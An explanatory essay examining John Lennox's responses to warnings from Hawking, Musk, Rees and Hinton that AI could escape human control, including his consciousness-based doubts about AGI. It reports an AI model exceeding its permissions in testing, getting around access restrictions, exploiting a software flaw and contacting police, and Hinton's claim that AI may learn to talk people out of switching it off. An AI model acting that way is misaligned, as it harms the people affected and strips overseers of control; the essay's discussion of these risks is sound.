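# John Lennox's response to warnings that AI could endanger humanity

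## Who is John Lennox, and which warnings about AI does he answer?

John Lennox is an emeritus professor of mathematics at Oxford and a prominent Christian apologist, or public defender of the faith. Since 2020 he has written three books that deal with artificial intelligence. In these books and in many lectures and interviews, he responds to scientists and entrepreneurs who warn that advanced AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Researchers call such dangers existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Lennox takes the people who give these warnings seriously, but he worries more about the surveillance that existing AI makes possible than about machines that outthink us, and he interprets the whole subject through the Bible.

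Lennox trained in pure mathematics. In an interview with The Master's University, a Christian college in California, the host credited him with over 70 mathematical papers, two research-level algebra texts and doctorates from Cambridge and Cardiff. The wider public knows him from his debates with the atheists Richard Dawkins and Christopher Hitchens. He is not an AI researcher. In a preface that The Daily Declaration's *John Lennox on AI* quotes, he describes his background as mathematics and the philosophy of science, "not directly in AI", and says he is writing at the level of the public understanding of science.

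Lennox took up the subject of AI after the organisers of a conference of Christian leaders in London asked him to speak about it. He told them they had the wrong person, but they replied that they wanted a talk on the biblical view of human beings, which rests on the claim in Genesis that God made humans in his own image. In Mind Matters' *Why Oxford’s John Lennox Wrote a Book on AI Promises and Threats* (2021), he also traces his interest to C. S. Lewis's novel *That Hideous Strength*, in which scientists preserve a human brain to increase their power. He therefore started by asking what a human being is, and came later to the question of whether people can keep control of their machines.

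Lennox now quotes the Cambridge physicist Stephen Hawking with approval on AI, though he earlier opposed him on God. In 2010 Hawking published *The Grand Design* with Leonard Mlodinow, arguing that the universe needed no creator. Lennox answered a year later with a 96-page book, which Grace Evangelical Society's *God and Stephen Hawking* reviews. His own page for the book, also titled *God and Stephen Hawking*, is combative: "It is a grandiose claim to have banished God." Lennox can consistently reject Hawking's view of God and accept his view of AI, but Hawking was not an AI researcher, and neither is Lennox.

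### The three books

Lennox's book *2084: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* came out in June 2020. The title echoes Orwell's *1984*. Peter Atkins, an atheist chemist at Oxford, suggested it to Lennox in the car on the way to a debate between them. Lennox told Mind Matters that he wanted to make people, especially Christians, less afraid of useful AI, and to "take some of the hype out" of the speculative kind. In the book, he compares technologists' visions of the future with the biblical books of Daniel and Revelation.

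Lennox rewrote the book after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *2084 and the AI Revolution, Updated and Expanded Edition* (Lennox, 2024) came out in November 2024 with 17 chapters, up from 13. Among the book's topics, Lennox's page for it lists large language models (the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT), data collection and thought control, virtual reality, regulation, experts' disagreements about where AI is going, and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present moral choices.

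The third book, *God, AI and the End of History* (Lennox, 2025), published on 17 July 2025, expounds the Book of Revelation over 608 pages and connects its visions with a possible machine superintelligence. In a February 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Lennox said that many people mistake it for his latest book on AI. The publishers liked the passages on technology and wanted them reflected in the title. His considered view of AI itself is in the 2024 volume.

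### Narrow AI and AGI

Lennox nearly always begins his interviews on AI by distinguishing narrow AI from other kinds. He defines narrow AI as a system that does one thing that normally takes human intelligence, and his usual example is diagnosing disease from chest X-rays. Leading doctors label a million images of lungs with the diseases they show. An algorithm then compares a new patient's X-ray with the million on file, finds the nearest match, and within seconds gives a diagnosis that is often better than the local hospital's. In CrossExamined's July broadcast *2084 with Dr. John Lennox* (2020), he says that the machine only simulates intelligence, and that the real intelligence belongs to the engineers, the programmers and the doctors who labelled the X-rays.

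This description of how such systems work is slightly inaccurate. During training, a modern image classifier adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its outputs fit the doctors' labels. Afterwards it normally works from those numbers alone, without searching through stored X-rays. Lennox was more accurate in Bible Gateway's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity*, an interview about the 2020 book, where he spoke of the system extracting statistics about visual patterns. One of the warnings below depends on this difference.

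Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system able to do any intellectual task a human can. Lennox uses the term more broadly, for the quest to create a superintelligence, an intelligence far above the human level in nearly every field. He includes two routes to it. One is to enhance existing people with drugs, implants and genetic engineering. The other doesn't rely on biology, and is either to build an intelligent machine from scratch or to copy the contents of a human mind onto silicon.

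That breadth causes problems later. Hawking, Musk and Hinton were warning about machines, while transhumanism is the project of using technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, including death. The two face different obstacles, so a good argument against uploading brains doesn't answer Hinton's warning.

The division was also easier to apply in 2020 than it is now. In the lecture *2084*, posted in December 2023, Lennox (2023) counted ChatGPT as narrow AI. In the February 2026 interview he still began with systems designed to do "one and only one thing". A few minutes later he described how ChatGPT had taken about 30 seconds to draft a usable film scene illustrating a saying of Jesus, and had then offered him camera directions. He said it could give "advice on any topic". He also granted that AI systems now show agency, "in a very restricted but real sense". The most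 widely used AI of 2026 is therefore plainly not narrow by his definition, but it is not a superintelligence either.

### Hawking on extinction and on competence

Stephen Hawking had lost his speech to motor neurone disease, and Intel had built him a new communication system. Its software, from the British company SwiftKey, learned how he thought and suggested his next word. His most famous remark about AI was his answer to a question about this basic form of it, as reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* on 2 December 2014: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race."

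Hawking argued that a machine that matched or surpassed humans would take off on its own and redesign itself at an ever increasing rate. Humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and would be superseded. His argument does not assume that the machines would be hostile, but he did not tell the BBC how being superseded would lead to extinction. Rollo Carpenter, who created the conversation program Cleverbot, took a calmer view in the same report. He expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", though he conceded that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

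Hawking later made a better argument than the one he gave the BBC, because he explained what would have to go wrong. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he said in an online question-and-answer session in 2015. The remark reached a much larger public in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after his death. He reasoned that a superintelligent system will be extremely good at achieving its goals, and if those goals do not match ours, we are in trouble. He illustrated this with an anthill in the way of a building project. In AI research, "alignment" means the match between what a system pursues and what people want it to pursue.

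It is also the one Lennox uses. He quoted it to Bible Gateway while explaining what AGI is, and again in the 2023 lecture, where he presented it as a statement of the alignment problem. He did not quote the 2014 line about the end of the human race on either occasion. He came nearest to it when an interviewer from The Master's University asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking about superintelligence. "They're scared", Lennox said, because they fear losing control, and he likened this to the rebellion of the first humans in Genesis. *Brief Answers* is one of the two Hawking books that he now names as targets of *God and Stephen Hawking*.

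### Musk and the demon

Some weeks before Hawking spoke, an audience member asked Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, for his thoughts on AI. Silicon Republic reported that this was on 24 October 2014, at a symposium for the centenary of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Musk guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight. Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* includes his well-known remark, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." He then mentioned stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon but turns out to be wrong.

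Musk gave less reasoning for his warning than Hawking did. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, took him to mean that the technology could quickly spin out of its inventors' control. That seems right, but the demon story is an analogy about overconfidence, and Musk did not explain how an AI system would escape control. His other comparison did not help much either. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, he said that HAL 9000, the murderous computer of the *Space Odyssey* series, would be "like a puppy dog" beside what is possible. He offered a strong hunch that day and asked for regulators.

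In the 2024 edition of *2084*, Lennox contrasts two rich Americans: Bill Gates, who sees vast potential benefit in AI, and Musk, who thinks it risks "summoning the demon" and is "more dangerous than nukes", a phrase from a tweet of August 2014. The Daily Declaration quotes the passage, which runs from pages 58 to 60. Lennox cites Musk to show that influential people disagree, in a chapter on where humanity is going. The July 2020 CrossExamined broadcast about *2084* opens with the words "Summoning a demon", but the host, Frank Turek, says them, and Lennox's first reply is about the lockdown in Oxford.

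### Rees and Hinton

Martin Rees, a cosmologist and for many years Britain's Astronomer Royal, makes a forecast more than a warning. He writes that biological brains have produced all culture and science so far, but he expects their few tens of millennia of abstract thought to be a short prelude to "the more powerful intellects" of non-biological minds in an age after humans. In the far future, he predicts, machines will understand the cosmos better than any human mind. Lennox quotes this in the 2020 book, and Mind Matters put it to him on publication day in *Exclusive!: John Lennox Answers Our Questions About AI in 2084* (2020). In June 2022, in the C.S. Lewis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impacts on Humanity*, he cited Rees for the view that the dominant intelligences a few centuries from now may have no emotional resonance with us. He used the first passage again in the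 2023 lecture.

In these lines, Rees describes a succession over centuries rather than an accident or an escape. Lennox cites him mainly as an authority. He told the C.S. Lewis Institute that he takes AGI seriously in his book because leading scientists do, and gave Rees as his example. That is a fair reason to look into a claim but weak evidence that the claim is true, particularly when the scientist's field is astronomy.

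Geoffrey Hinton is harder to discount because he helped build the technology. His work on neural networks, computer systems that loosely imitate the structure of the brain, underlies most of today's AI. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that it was as if "aliens have landed on our planet" and people had failed to notice because the aliens speak such good English. That same week, Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported his fear that machines will overtake human intelligence, with no clear way for us to survive it.

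In 2023, Lennox read his audience a passage from Hinton's interview that October with the American television programme *60 Minutes*. Hinton argued that people design the learning algorithm, which then works on data and produces a complicated network that is good at doing things, but "we don't actually know what's going on" inside it. He said such systems might escape control by "writing their own computer code to modify themselves". *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (Hogg, 2023) reported that, in the same interview, Hinton predicted AI would learn to talk people out of switching it off.

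Lennox says the intelligence in an AI system is the programmers' own. Hinton argues that the programmers wrote only the learning procedure, and that what the network then learned is largely opaque to them. Lennox quotes him on this but says later in the same lecture that the X-ray system simply follows its program. He does not try to reconcile the two claims. He also presents a view opposed to Hinton's, citing a "famous web engine developer" who thinks AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster. The words are from Marc Andreessen, the browser pioneer and investor.

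In an excerpt from his book, Lennox (2020) also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, whose imagined futures matter a good deal to Lennox's reading of Revelation, and the director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who speaks of hazards from the misuse of AI. In the same excerpt, Lennox compares AI with nuclear energy, because atomic research led to both power stations and an arms race. In his 2023 lecture, he cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell on how to keep a machine's goals subordinate to human ones, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the need for regulation.

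### The warnings in 2026

Part of what Hawking and Hinton described has become ordinary. Software that writes and tests other software on its own was speculation in 2014. In February 2026 Lennox retold the story of a developer who dictated what he wanted from an app, went away for some hours and came back to find it finished. This is still some way short of a machine that redesigns itself until no one can keep up with it, but the first step of Hawking's argument is much easier to imagine than it was. Little of the centuries-long period Rees described has passed.

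Associated Press' *AI Apocalypse?* (2025) described Hinton, then 77, as a kind of modern-day prophet who was still raising the alarm about uncontrolled and unregulated AI. In One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he sees no chance of stopping development, and his only hope is finding out how to build a superintelligence that "doesn't want to get rid of people". Lennox probably has Hinton in mind when, in the 2026 interview, he speaks of Nobel Prize winners in the field who are scared that they cannot control what they have made.

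Musk signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In the same year he founded xAI, which builds such systems. This does not show that his 2014 warning was wrong, since a person can believe a technology is dangerous and still prefer to be among those who make it. But it does make him less credible than Hinton, who left his job at Google before giving his warning.

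## Which of these fears does Lennox share?

Lennox takes the loss of control over AI more seriously now than he did in 2020, but he still worries more about what people will do with it. In his interview with The Master's University, the host asked him whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that superintelligence is a real danger. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in 2021, because Lennox mentions that his book *Cosmic Chemistry* had come out two weeks earlier.

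### The answer about Musk and Hawking

Lennox did not answer yes or no. He said that nobody yet knows what human beings can do, then turned to the Book of Revelation, where he finds hints of a worldwide system of economic control. He said there was "a lot of hype about this" and that no one knew when it would happen. He was more certain about surveillance, which he said was growing to a frightening degree in parts of the world, and he pointed out that AGI had played no part in it.

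Lennox returned to the two men only after the host had moved on to whether "we" should do AI research. He said they were scared of losing control and compared this with the rebellion in Genesis, which brought ruin on humans and the world. He said some people think our own creations might one day get out of control and destroy us, then added that "all of this is speculation". He advised against being afraid of AI but said to be wary of certain ideas that people attach to it, especially those that deny that God made humans in his image.

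Lennox explains why Hawking and Musk are afraid without saying that he shares their fear. The Genesis comparison makes their fear easier for Christians to understand, but it is not evidence that the fear is justified. It also changes Hawking's argument, which requires only a capable machine whose goals differ from ours, not a rebellion.

Lennox's answer mixes three fears, and he has a different view of each. The first is that machines will pursue the wrong goals, the second is that people will use AI to do harm, and the third is that states and companies will use it to gather power that nobody can check.

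### Machines that pursue the wrong goals

Lennox accepts that this could happen. Tripp Parker, an AI engineer who reviewed Lennox's 2020 book for the group AI and Faith, praised him for endorsing Hawking's remark about competence and malice. Parker noted that a nuclear bomb can kill you without hating you. In his experience, people who build AI are concerned about exactly this kind of danger, which popular books neglect.

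Lennox has changed his mind about how close the danger is. In June 2020 he told Mind Matters that there was "very little" reason to believe our machines would become smarter than us. He sounded more worried in about April 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In The Singju Post's *John Lennox Unlocks the Truth about AI, Consciousness, and God*, he recalled a mathematician's observation that God lost control of his creations and that we risk losing control of ours. "I think she's got a very real point," he said. He thought people were on the edge of a technology that they did not understand and that "could run amok in some way or other". He called Musk's demand for a pause a knee-jerk reaction, but was glad somebody was saying stop.

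Later that year, in Lanier Theological Library's *Episode 166 AI and the Future of Humanity* (2023), he said the control problem had come "very much closer to us in time" than people had thought when he wrote *2084*. He gave Hinton's reason, that even the leading engineers do not know exactly how these systems work. He remained sceptical that AGI would arrive within a few years, mainly because of his views on consciousness.

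Even so, Lennox avoided choosing between Hinton and Hinton's critics. In his 2023 lecture, he read out Marc Andreessen's dismissal of AI doom and then Hinton's warning, with only the words "But here is a different view" between them. He introduced both passages as responses to surveillance, though neither mentions it, and after reading them he moved on to define AI.

Lennox agrees with each man in part. Like Andreessen, he thinks that a machine is not alive. But Andreessen concludes from this that a machine has no goals and therefore won't try to kill anyone, which doesn't follow. A chess program isn't alive, and it still plays to win. Lennox could have answered Andreessen with the Hawking quotation about misaligned goals that he used later in the same lecture.

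### Misuse and the gathering of power

Lennox told Mind Matters in 2020 that powerful forces controlling people was "the much greater danger", because it comes from narrow AI that is already in use. He made the same point to The Master's University, saying that surveillance is scary because it "doesn't require any new technology".

His examples of misuse run from fraud to war. A father gets a call in his daughter's voice, cloned by a machine, asking for a thousand dollars to fly home. The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warns that faked videos could disrupt elections. Armies send out swarms of armed drones. In each case the tool works as intended, but someone uses it for a bad purpose.

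When Lennox speaks about power, he most often cites Xinjiang in western China, where the state uses cameras to watch the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Some of the cameras can recognise people from behind by their walk. Lennox grants that police could use them to pick a terrorist out of a football crowd, but in Xinjiang the state uses them to suppress a whole culture. In his preface to the 2024 edition, he estimates that the government has imprisoned between 800,000 and two million people, and says that the UN has classified their treatment as attempted genocide. This overstates the position of the UN, whose human rights office wrote in 2022 of possible crimes against humanity. But Lennox is right that surveillance on this scale did not need AGI.

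His account of China's social credit system needs more caution. In the passage The Daily Declaration quotes, the state gives each citizen a number of points, "let's say 300". Citizens gain more by paying debts on time, giving blood or reporting someone who has a lot of foreign currency, and the points bring better jobs, mortgages and school places. But the same passage discusses what may happen "if and when" the state standardises the system, so the unified version is still a forecast. In the April 2023 interview, Lennox said that views differed widely on how far China had got.

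Lennox also worries about how companies collect and use personal data. When he buys a book online, the seller records the purchase and recommends others. He says that firms also sell such information to third parties without the buyer's knowledge. He tells of a robot vacuum cleaner whose camera sent pictures of a woman's sitting room to a business, and she then saw advertisements for matching curtains. Like the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, he calls this surveillance capitalism, and he admits that he carries a smartphone himself.

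Lennox connects the two cases with a point from an article he often cites, that the West already has all the equipment and the only difference is that no central authority controls it yet. The warning is useful, but "only" is too strong, because courts, elections and a free press also make it harder for a Western government to combine that equipment and use it as China does.

He also argues that concentrated power is dangerous because it makes agreements unenforceable. Agreements work, he says, among roughly equal parties, because each can retaliate if another breaks its word. Hitler made treaties while he was weak and broke them once he was strong. Lennox cites Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever controls AI will control the world, and suspects that Putin may be right. If AI gives one state or company overwhelming power, nobody can hold that state or company to its promises. Lennox applies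 the argument to human rulers, but it would apply just as well to a machine that no one could switch off.

By 2026 he was directing this suspicion at the people who promise to make AI safe. In The Diary Of CEO's *Christian Apologist* (2026), an interview released on 4 June, he imagined those in power agreeing that AI needs ethical control but insisting they must continue their research to make it safe for everyone else. Christian Today reported that he called this a potential "colossal power grab". The charge is plausible, since a company can use warnings about a dangerous technology to justify building it first. But the charge concerns the company's motives, and the danger could be real even if the company profits from talking about it.

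### Nuclear energy, knives and slow ethics

All three fears rest on Lennox's claim that technology advances much faster than the ethics needed to control it. He finds the Asilomar principles, guidelines for AI that came out of a conference in California, sensible, but says the difficulty is getting rules from the boardroom wall into the hearts of the executives. He adds that people in the West no longer share an ethical outlook, so whoever programs a self-driving car must use their own values to decide whom it should hit when it cannot avoid everyone. Vast sums of money also push developers towards the principle that worries him most, "if it can be done, it must be done".

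In the 2020 book, Lennox compares AI to nuclear energy instead of electricity, the usual comparison. He thinks AI's problems may be even greater than nuclear energy's because far more people can get hold of it. "You cannot build a nuclear bomb in your bedroom," he writes, but you can hack your way around the world from there. This is true of using AI but much less true of training the most powerful models, which takes huge and expensive data centres. Governments can find and inspect those, much as they inspect nuclear plants, so the comparison is more useful to regulators than Lennox suggests.

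Lennox's favourite comparison is with a sharp knife, which a surgeon can use to save a life and a murderer to take one. At The Master's University he applied it to narrow AI, but he told the Centre for Public Christianity that "any form of AI is like a knife". He used it again at a Christian conference in September 2026, as Klett reported in *AI could become a ‘very dangerous master’, warns John Lennox*. The analogy fits deepfakes, drones and the cameras in Xinjiang well, and it rightly places responsibility on people for how they use their tools.

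The knife comparison does not fit a system that acts against its user's wishes. Unlike a knife, an AI agent must choose its own steps when it carries out a task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that during tests and internal work, the company's model Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the cases involved websites run by US government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model told a local police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case.

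Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, and it was still able to intervene. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. People had therefore not lost control in the sense that Hawking and Hinton fear, and the cases do not require a conscious or hostile machine. But they do show, on a small scale, a capable system doing things its users did not want, and better morals among those users would not have been enough to prevent this. Lennox himself had granted in February 2026 that AI systems have a restricted but real agency, which a knife lacks.

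### Should present harms come first?

Lennox could best reply that present harms deserve priority. The Uyghurs are suffering now, and we know a good deal about how it happens and who is responsible, whereas nobody knows when a superintelligence will arrive or what it will do. Limits on data collection and on the power of large companies would help people today, and might also slow a reckless race to build more powerful AI.

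Lennox's attack on longtermism gives this reply a moral basis. He says longtermists want to stop spending money on the world's poor and instead spend it on protecting billions of beings who may never exist, and he considers this a denial of the command to love your neighbour. Caring about the far future doesn't require anyone to abandon the poor, so he is attacking an extreme version of the view. Still, he is right that possible people should not simply displace real ones.

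The reply justifies working on surveillance now, but it doesn't justify putting off work on controlling AI. If Hinton is right, superintelligence threatens people who are already alive, and they are Lennox's neighbours too. Hinton also takes present harms seriously. The University of Oxford's *We Might Be Doomed, but It's Not a New Idea* lists fake videos, job losses, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons among the dangers he sees, but he ranks the threat from superintelligence above them all. Learning to control AI may also take years, so waiting until the danger is obvious could be a mistake.

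### What Lennox recommends

Lennox wants regulation. The page for his 2024 book refers to an "urgent need for regulation and control", and in 2023 he was surprised that Britain was not taking the matter as seriously as some other countries. In his lecture that year, he recommended three principles from Stuart Russell to governments. An AI system should aim only to realise human goals, remain uncertain what those goals are so that it keeps asking, and learn about them by observing human behaviour. These principles directly address the fear that AI will have the wrong goals, though they are design instructions for machines more than laws. Lennox said that how far anyone could realise them was "another huge question".

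Lennox doubts that regulation will be enough. After the lecture, a questioner worried that North Korea or some very rich villain would overtake everyone who agreed to a six-month pause. Lennox shared the worry and saw no easy answer. He said he was "torn in two directions" because experts should write the best rules they can, but rules do not change people's hearts.

He therefore wants Christians to work in AI research and apply their ethical principles there. His example is Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whose smartwatch can detect that its wearer is about to have a seizure. Such people could refuse to build tools of oppression and could argue for better uses of AI. They would be less able to solve Hinton's problem through good character alone, because it would not show them what a network has learned. They could help by doing technical research on control,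 but when someone at the lecture asked about careers in AI, Lennox recommended narrow AI, particularly in medicine, or work as an ethicist.

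## Why does Lennox doubt predictions of general machine intelligence?

Lennox doubts these predictions mainly because human intelligence comes with consciousness, meaning subjective experience such as seeing red or feeling pain. In 2020 he told Mind Matters that the chance of anyone building a superintelligence that exceeds human capacity in every direction was "very slim", because no scientist knows what consciousness is. He also thought it was always dangerous to extrapolate exponentially from recent progress.

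He makes his case in conversation more than in formal steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Human intelligence is conscious. Nobody knows what consciousness is, so nobody knows how to build it.
2. An AI system only simulates intelligence. The real intelligence belongs to its makers.
3. Information and mind are not material, so matter alone cannot produce them.
4. People are confident about conscious machines because they assume that unguided nature has already produced minds, and that assumption is false.

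Conclusion: it is very unlikely that anyone will build a machine whose real intelligence surpasses ours in every direction.

If "real" intelligence includes consciousness, the premises support the conclusion, but the conclusion then implies little about what an unconscious machine could do. To show that machines will stay less capable than people, Lennox would also have to show that a machine can't match human abilities without being conscious.

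### Building what nobody understands

Lennox told CrossExamined in July 2020 that "nobody has the faintest idea what consciousness is." He called this the biggest barrier to the whole project and said he would stay extremely sceptical until someone told him what consciousness is and how to reproduce it. He then imagined dying that minute, and asked what would have gone and what would have to be added to bring him back. Even if scientists could assemble a whole organism from its molecules upwards, he said, nobody knows whether it would be alive, though he suspected it would not.

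Lennox is right that there is no agreed theory of consciousness. But people often make things they don't understand. Brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew that yeast was alive, and parents have conscious children without any theory of consciousness. The lack of a theory makes it hard to build a conscious machine on purpose, but it does not rule out building one by accident. In the April 2023 interview that The Singju Post transcribed, Lennox dismissed the idea that existing machines are conscious as "nonsense". He may well be right, but he should be less sure, because it is hard to be certain which things lack consciousness if nobody knows what it is.

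Materialists, who hold that everything that exists is physical, can answer that death might end a process in the body without removing any ingredient, just as no water goes missing when a whirlpool stops. Doctors can sometimes restart the process with an electric shock to the heart. But Lennox has a real point, because this answer doesn't explain why the process should feel like anything from the inside.

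### Simulation and the Chinese room

Lennox likes to quote the title of a paper by Joseph Mellichamp, an early AI researcher and a friend of his: "The artificial in artificial intelligence is real." He defends the idea with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a man is locked in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man knows no Chinese, but the rules tell him which symbols to send back, so the people outside think he understands Chinese. Lennox concludes that a machine could pass the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, which is to seem human in conversation, without being conscious. He made the same point about ChatGPT, which he said did not understand its own output.

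The best-known reply comes from functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes and effects, not by the material it occurs in. A clock can be made of brass or plastic as long as it keeps time, and in their view a mind could be made of brain tissue or silicon. They say the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but the larger system of man, rulebook and files might. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word. Philosophers have argued about this since 1980 without settling it.

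Lennox's conclusion about machines depends on what counts as a mere simulation. Although a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, simulated addition produces the actual sum. The experience of understanding may be like the storm, in that simulating it doesn't produce it. Solving problems looks much more like addition, since a program that simulates good chess is playing good chess.

Chess is also a problem for the claim that a machine's intelligence belongs to its makers. In June 2020 Mind Matters asked Lennox about a passage by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on the dangers of AI. They pointed out that Deep Blue, the computer that became world champion at chess, could not even play checkers, "let alone drive a car or make a scientific discovery". The interviewer suggested that such a machine might have only its programmer's intelligence. "That is my own feeling," Lennox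 replied. But while Deep Blue's programmers deserve the credit for building it, it played chess better than they did, and they could not have beaten the world champion themselves. The gap is wider in systems that learn because, as Hinton explained, the engineers write the learning procedure but don't know in detail what it will produce.

Lennox takes a more mathematical version of the argument from Roger Penrose and finds it persuasive. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician's mind must be doing something that no algorithm does. The usual objection is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent. If your mind ran on an enormously complicated set of rules, you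 would have no way of seeing whether they were consistent, so, like the machine, you could not establish that the statement was true.

### Information and matter

Lennox's third argument starts with information, which AI systems depend on. He told CrossExamined that information is not material, though it often travels on a material carrier. He thinks the mind also transcends matter, and that nobody will create something immaterial, such as consciousness or thinking, out of a material base. Psephizo's *How should Christians respond to Artificial Intelligence?* quotes a passage from his book in which he suggests that information, life and consciousness point to a non-material source, "the Mind of God".

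Functionalists can accept Lennox's first step, that a sentence is not identical with any one material that carries it, because the same sentence can be printed in ink, spoken aloud or stored as electric charge. But they draw the opposite conclusion from his. If what matters is the pattern, and different materials can carry the same pattern, then silicon might carry the pattern that makes up a mind. His example also counts against him because computers are material, and they store and transform information. If information is immaterial, then being immaterial cannot be enough to keep something out of a machine.

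Lennox could answer that patterns of this kind need a mind to originate them, as he argues about DNA. But an AI system has minds behind it, those of its engineers. In his 1950 paper, Turing also considered the objection that God gives souls only to humans, and replied that this seemed to put a serious limit on God's omnipotence. If God can join a soul to a brain, a believer can't easily show that he would never join one to a machine. Lennox may have good theological grounds for thinking that God wouldn't do this, but they don't show that matter can't think.

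Lennox's two best allies do not accept this premise. Searle thought that brains produce minds by ordinary biology, and Penrose looks for the source of consciousness in quantum physics. Both doubt that running a program is enough to make a mind, but neither man's argument requires the mind to be immaterial.

### Does the confidence rest on materialism?

Lennox attributes AI enthusiasts' confidence to their worldview. He says that people who believe consciousness developed over billions of years through unguided natural processes will easily believe that conscious creatures can now build conscious machines. He calls the first belief a "dubious assumption" and says that years of research into the origin of life and consciousness have left almost impenetrable problems.

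This is probably a fair description of how many enthusiasts think. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network that reviewed the first edition, called his engagement with these secular worldviews one of the book's two main strengths. But explaining why people hold a belief does not show that it is false, and an unsolved problem in biology may still have a natural solution. Materialists also have positive evidence, since anaesthetics switch off consciousness and a brain injury can change a person's character. Lennox could reply that a damaged radio distorts a broadcast it did not produce, so I think this evidence is suggestive but not decisive.

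Lennox also makes a bolder argument, that materialism destroys reason. If thoughts are only electrochemical events in the brain, he writes in the 2020 book, they are "neither right nor wrong. They simply happen." But the electrical events in a pocket calculator also simply happen, and its answers are still right or wrong. Lennox would say that someone designed the calculator to get them right. Materialists answer that natural selection did something similar for brains by removing animals that were badly mistaken about their surroundings, though this is more convincing for beliefs about predators than for beliefs about metaphysics.

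Materialism does not imply that conscious machines are near. On the materialist account, consciousness took billions of years to evolve, and engineers might fail to reproduce it for centuries. People can also worry about AI without being materialists, as long as they think machines could become very capable, which is a separate question.

### The dam and the anthill

Hawking's warning concerns that separate question. He imagines you are in charge of a hydroelectric project whose reservoir will flood an anthill. You don't hate ants, but you need the dam to generate electricity, and the ants are given no weight in the plan, so they drown. Hawking says we should avoid putting humanity in the ants' position.

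The dam builder in the story is a conscious human being, but the valley would flood just the same if a program chose the site by comparing cost with expected output and other machines built the dam. For the harm to occur, the system must be good at selecting actions that bring about some result, the result must leave out something we need, and we must be unable to stop the system in time. None of these conditions requires the system to have feelings. In his review of Lennox's first edition, Parker quotes Stuart Russell, who similarly says that the main worry is "not spooky emergent consciousness" but the ability to make high-quality decisions.

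So the four arguments mostly don't apply to Hawking's warning. The dam program isn't conscious, so the danger doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to build consciousness. The program would still flood the valley if it only simulated planning, or if minds are immaterial and it has none.

Lennox could make better objections to the anthill illustration. Ants did not design the dam builder and can't test him beforehand or cut off his funding, whereas people can do all of this with an AI system. The illustration also describes what could happen if the gap in ability became very large, without showing that it will become that large or how likely we are to get the goals wrong. The first objection is about control and the second is about probability, and Lennox's arguments from consciousness don't support either.

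He came close to conceding this in 2020. After giving CrossExamined his reasons for doubt, he cited the historian Yuval Noah Harari and said that many AI researchers "don't bother with consciousness" because simulated intelligence appears to be enough for their purposes. "Now how far that's going to go, I just don't know," he said. He suggested that God had linked intelligence and consciousness in one being, and that AI might be an attempt to separate them. In 2023 he went further and said that for practical purposes, including the world economy, "you don't need consciousness".

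This is a large concession, because if researchers can separate the two, ignorance about consciousness may not stop them from building the kind of system Hawking feared, even though it is a barrier to making an artificial person. Lennox doesn't seem to have drawn this conclusion. When he discussed Max Tegmark with Robert Marks of Mind Matters, he called it "very grandiose" to say that AI would be a new form of life, and quoted Rosalind Picard's remark that an AI system is "no more alive than Microsoft Word". That is a good answer to the claim that AI would be alive. But in the same conversation he described Tegmark's three steps to world domination, none of which requires the machine to be alive: build human-level AGI, use it to create a superintelligence, then unleash it.

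Lennox may doubt AGI partly because of how he defines it. David Winyard, an engineer who reviewed Lennox's 2020 book for *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, summarised the AGI in it as "a conscious, self-improving, superintelligent computer system". If AGI has to be conscious by definition, then any doubt that computers can be conscious is also a doubt about AGI. But this definition excludes a system that is superintelligent and not conscious, which is the kind Hawking was describing.

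### The "pipe dream" and a proof about waves

In June 2026 Lennox told The Diary Of A CEO that AGI was "still a pipe dream", though he conceded that it was improving. The programme advertised the episode by claiming that a machine can never copy human consciousness and that AI "can do almost everything you can". The claims are compatible, but the second makes "pipe dream" an odd description of the technology.

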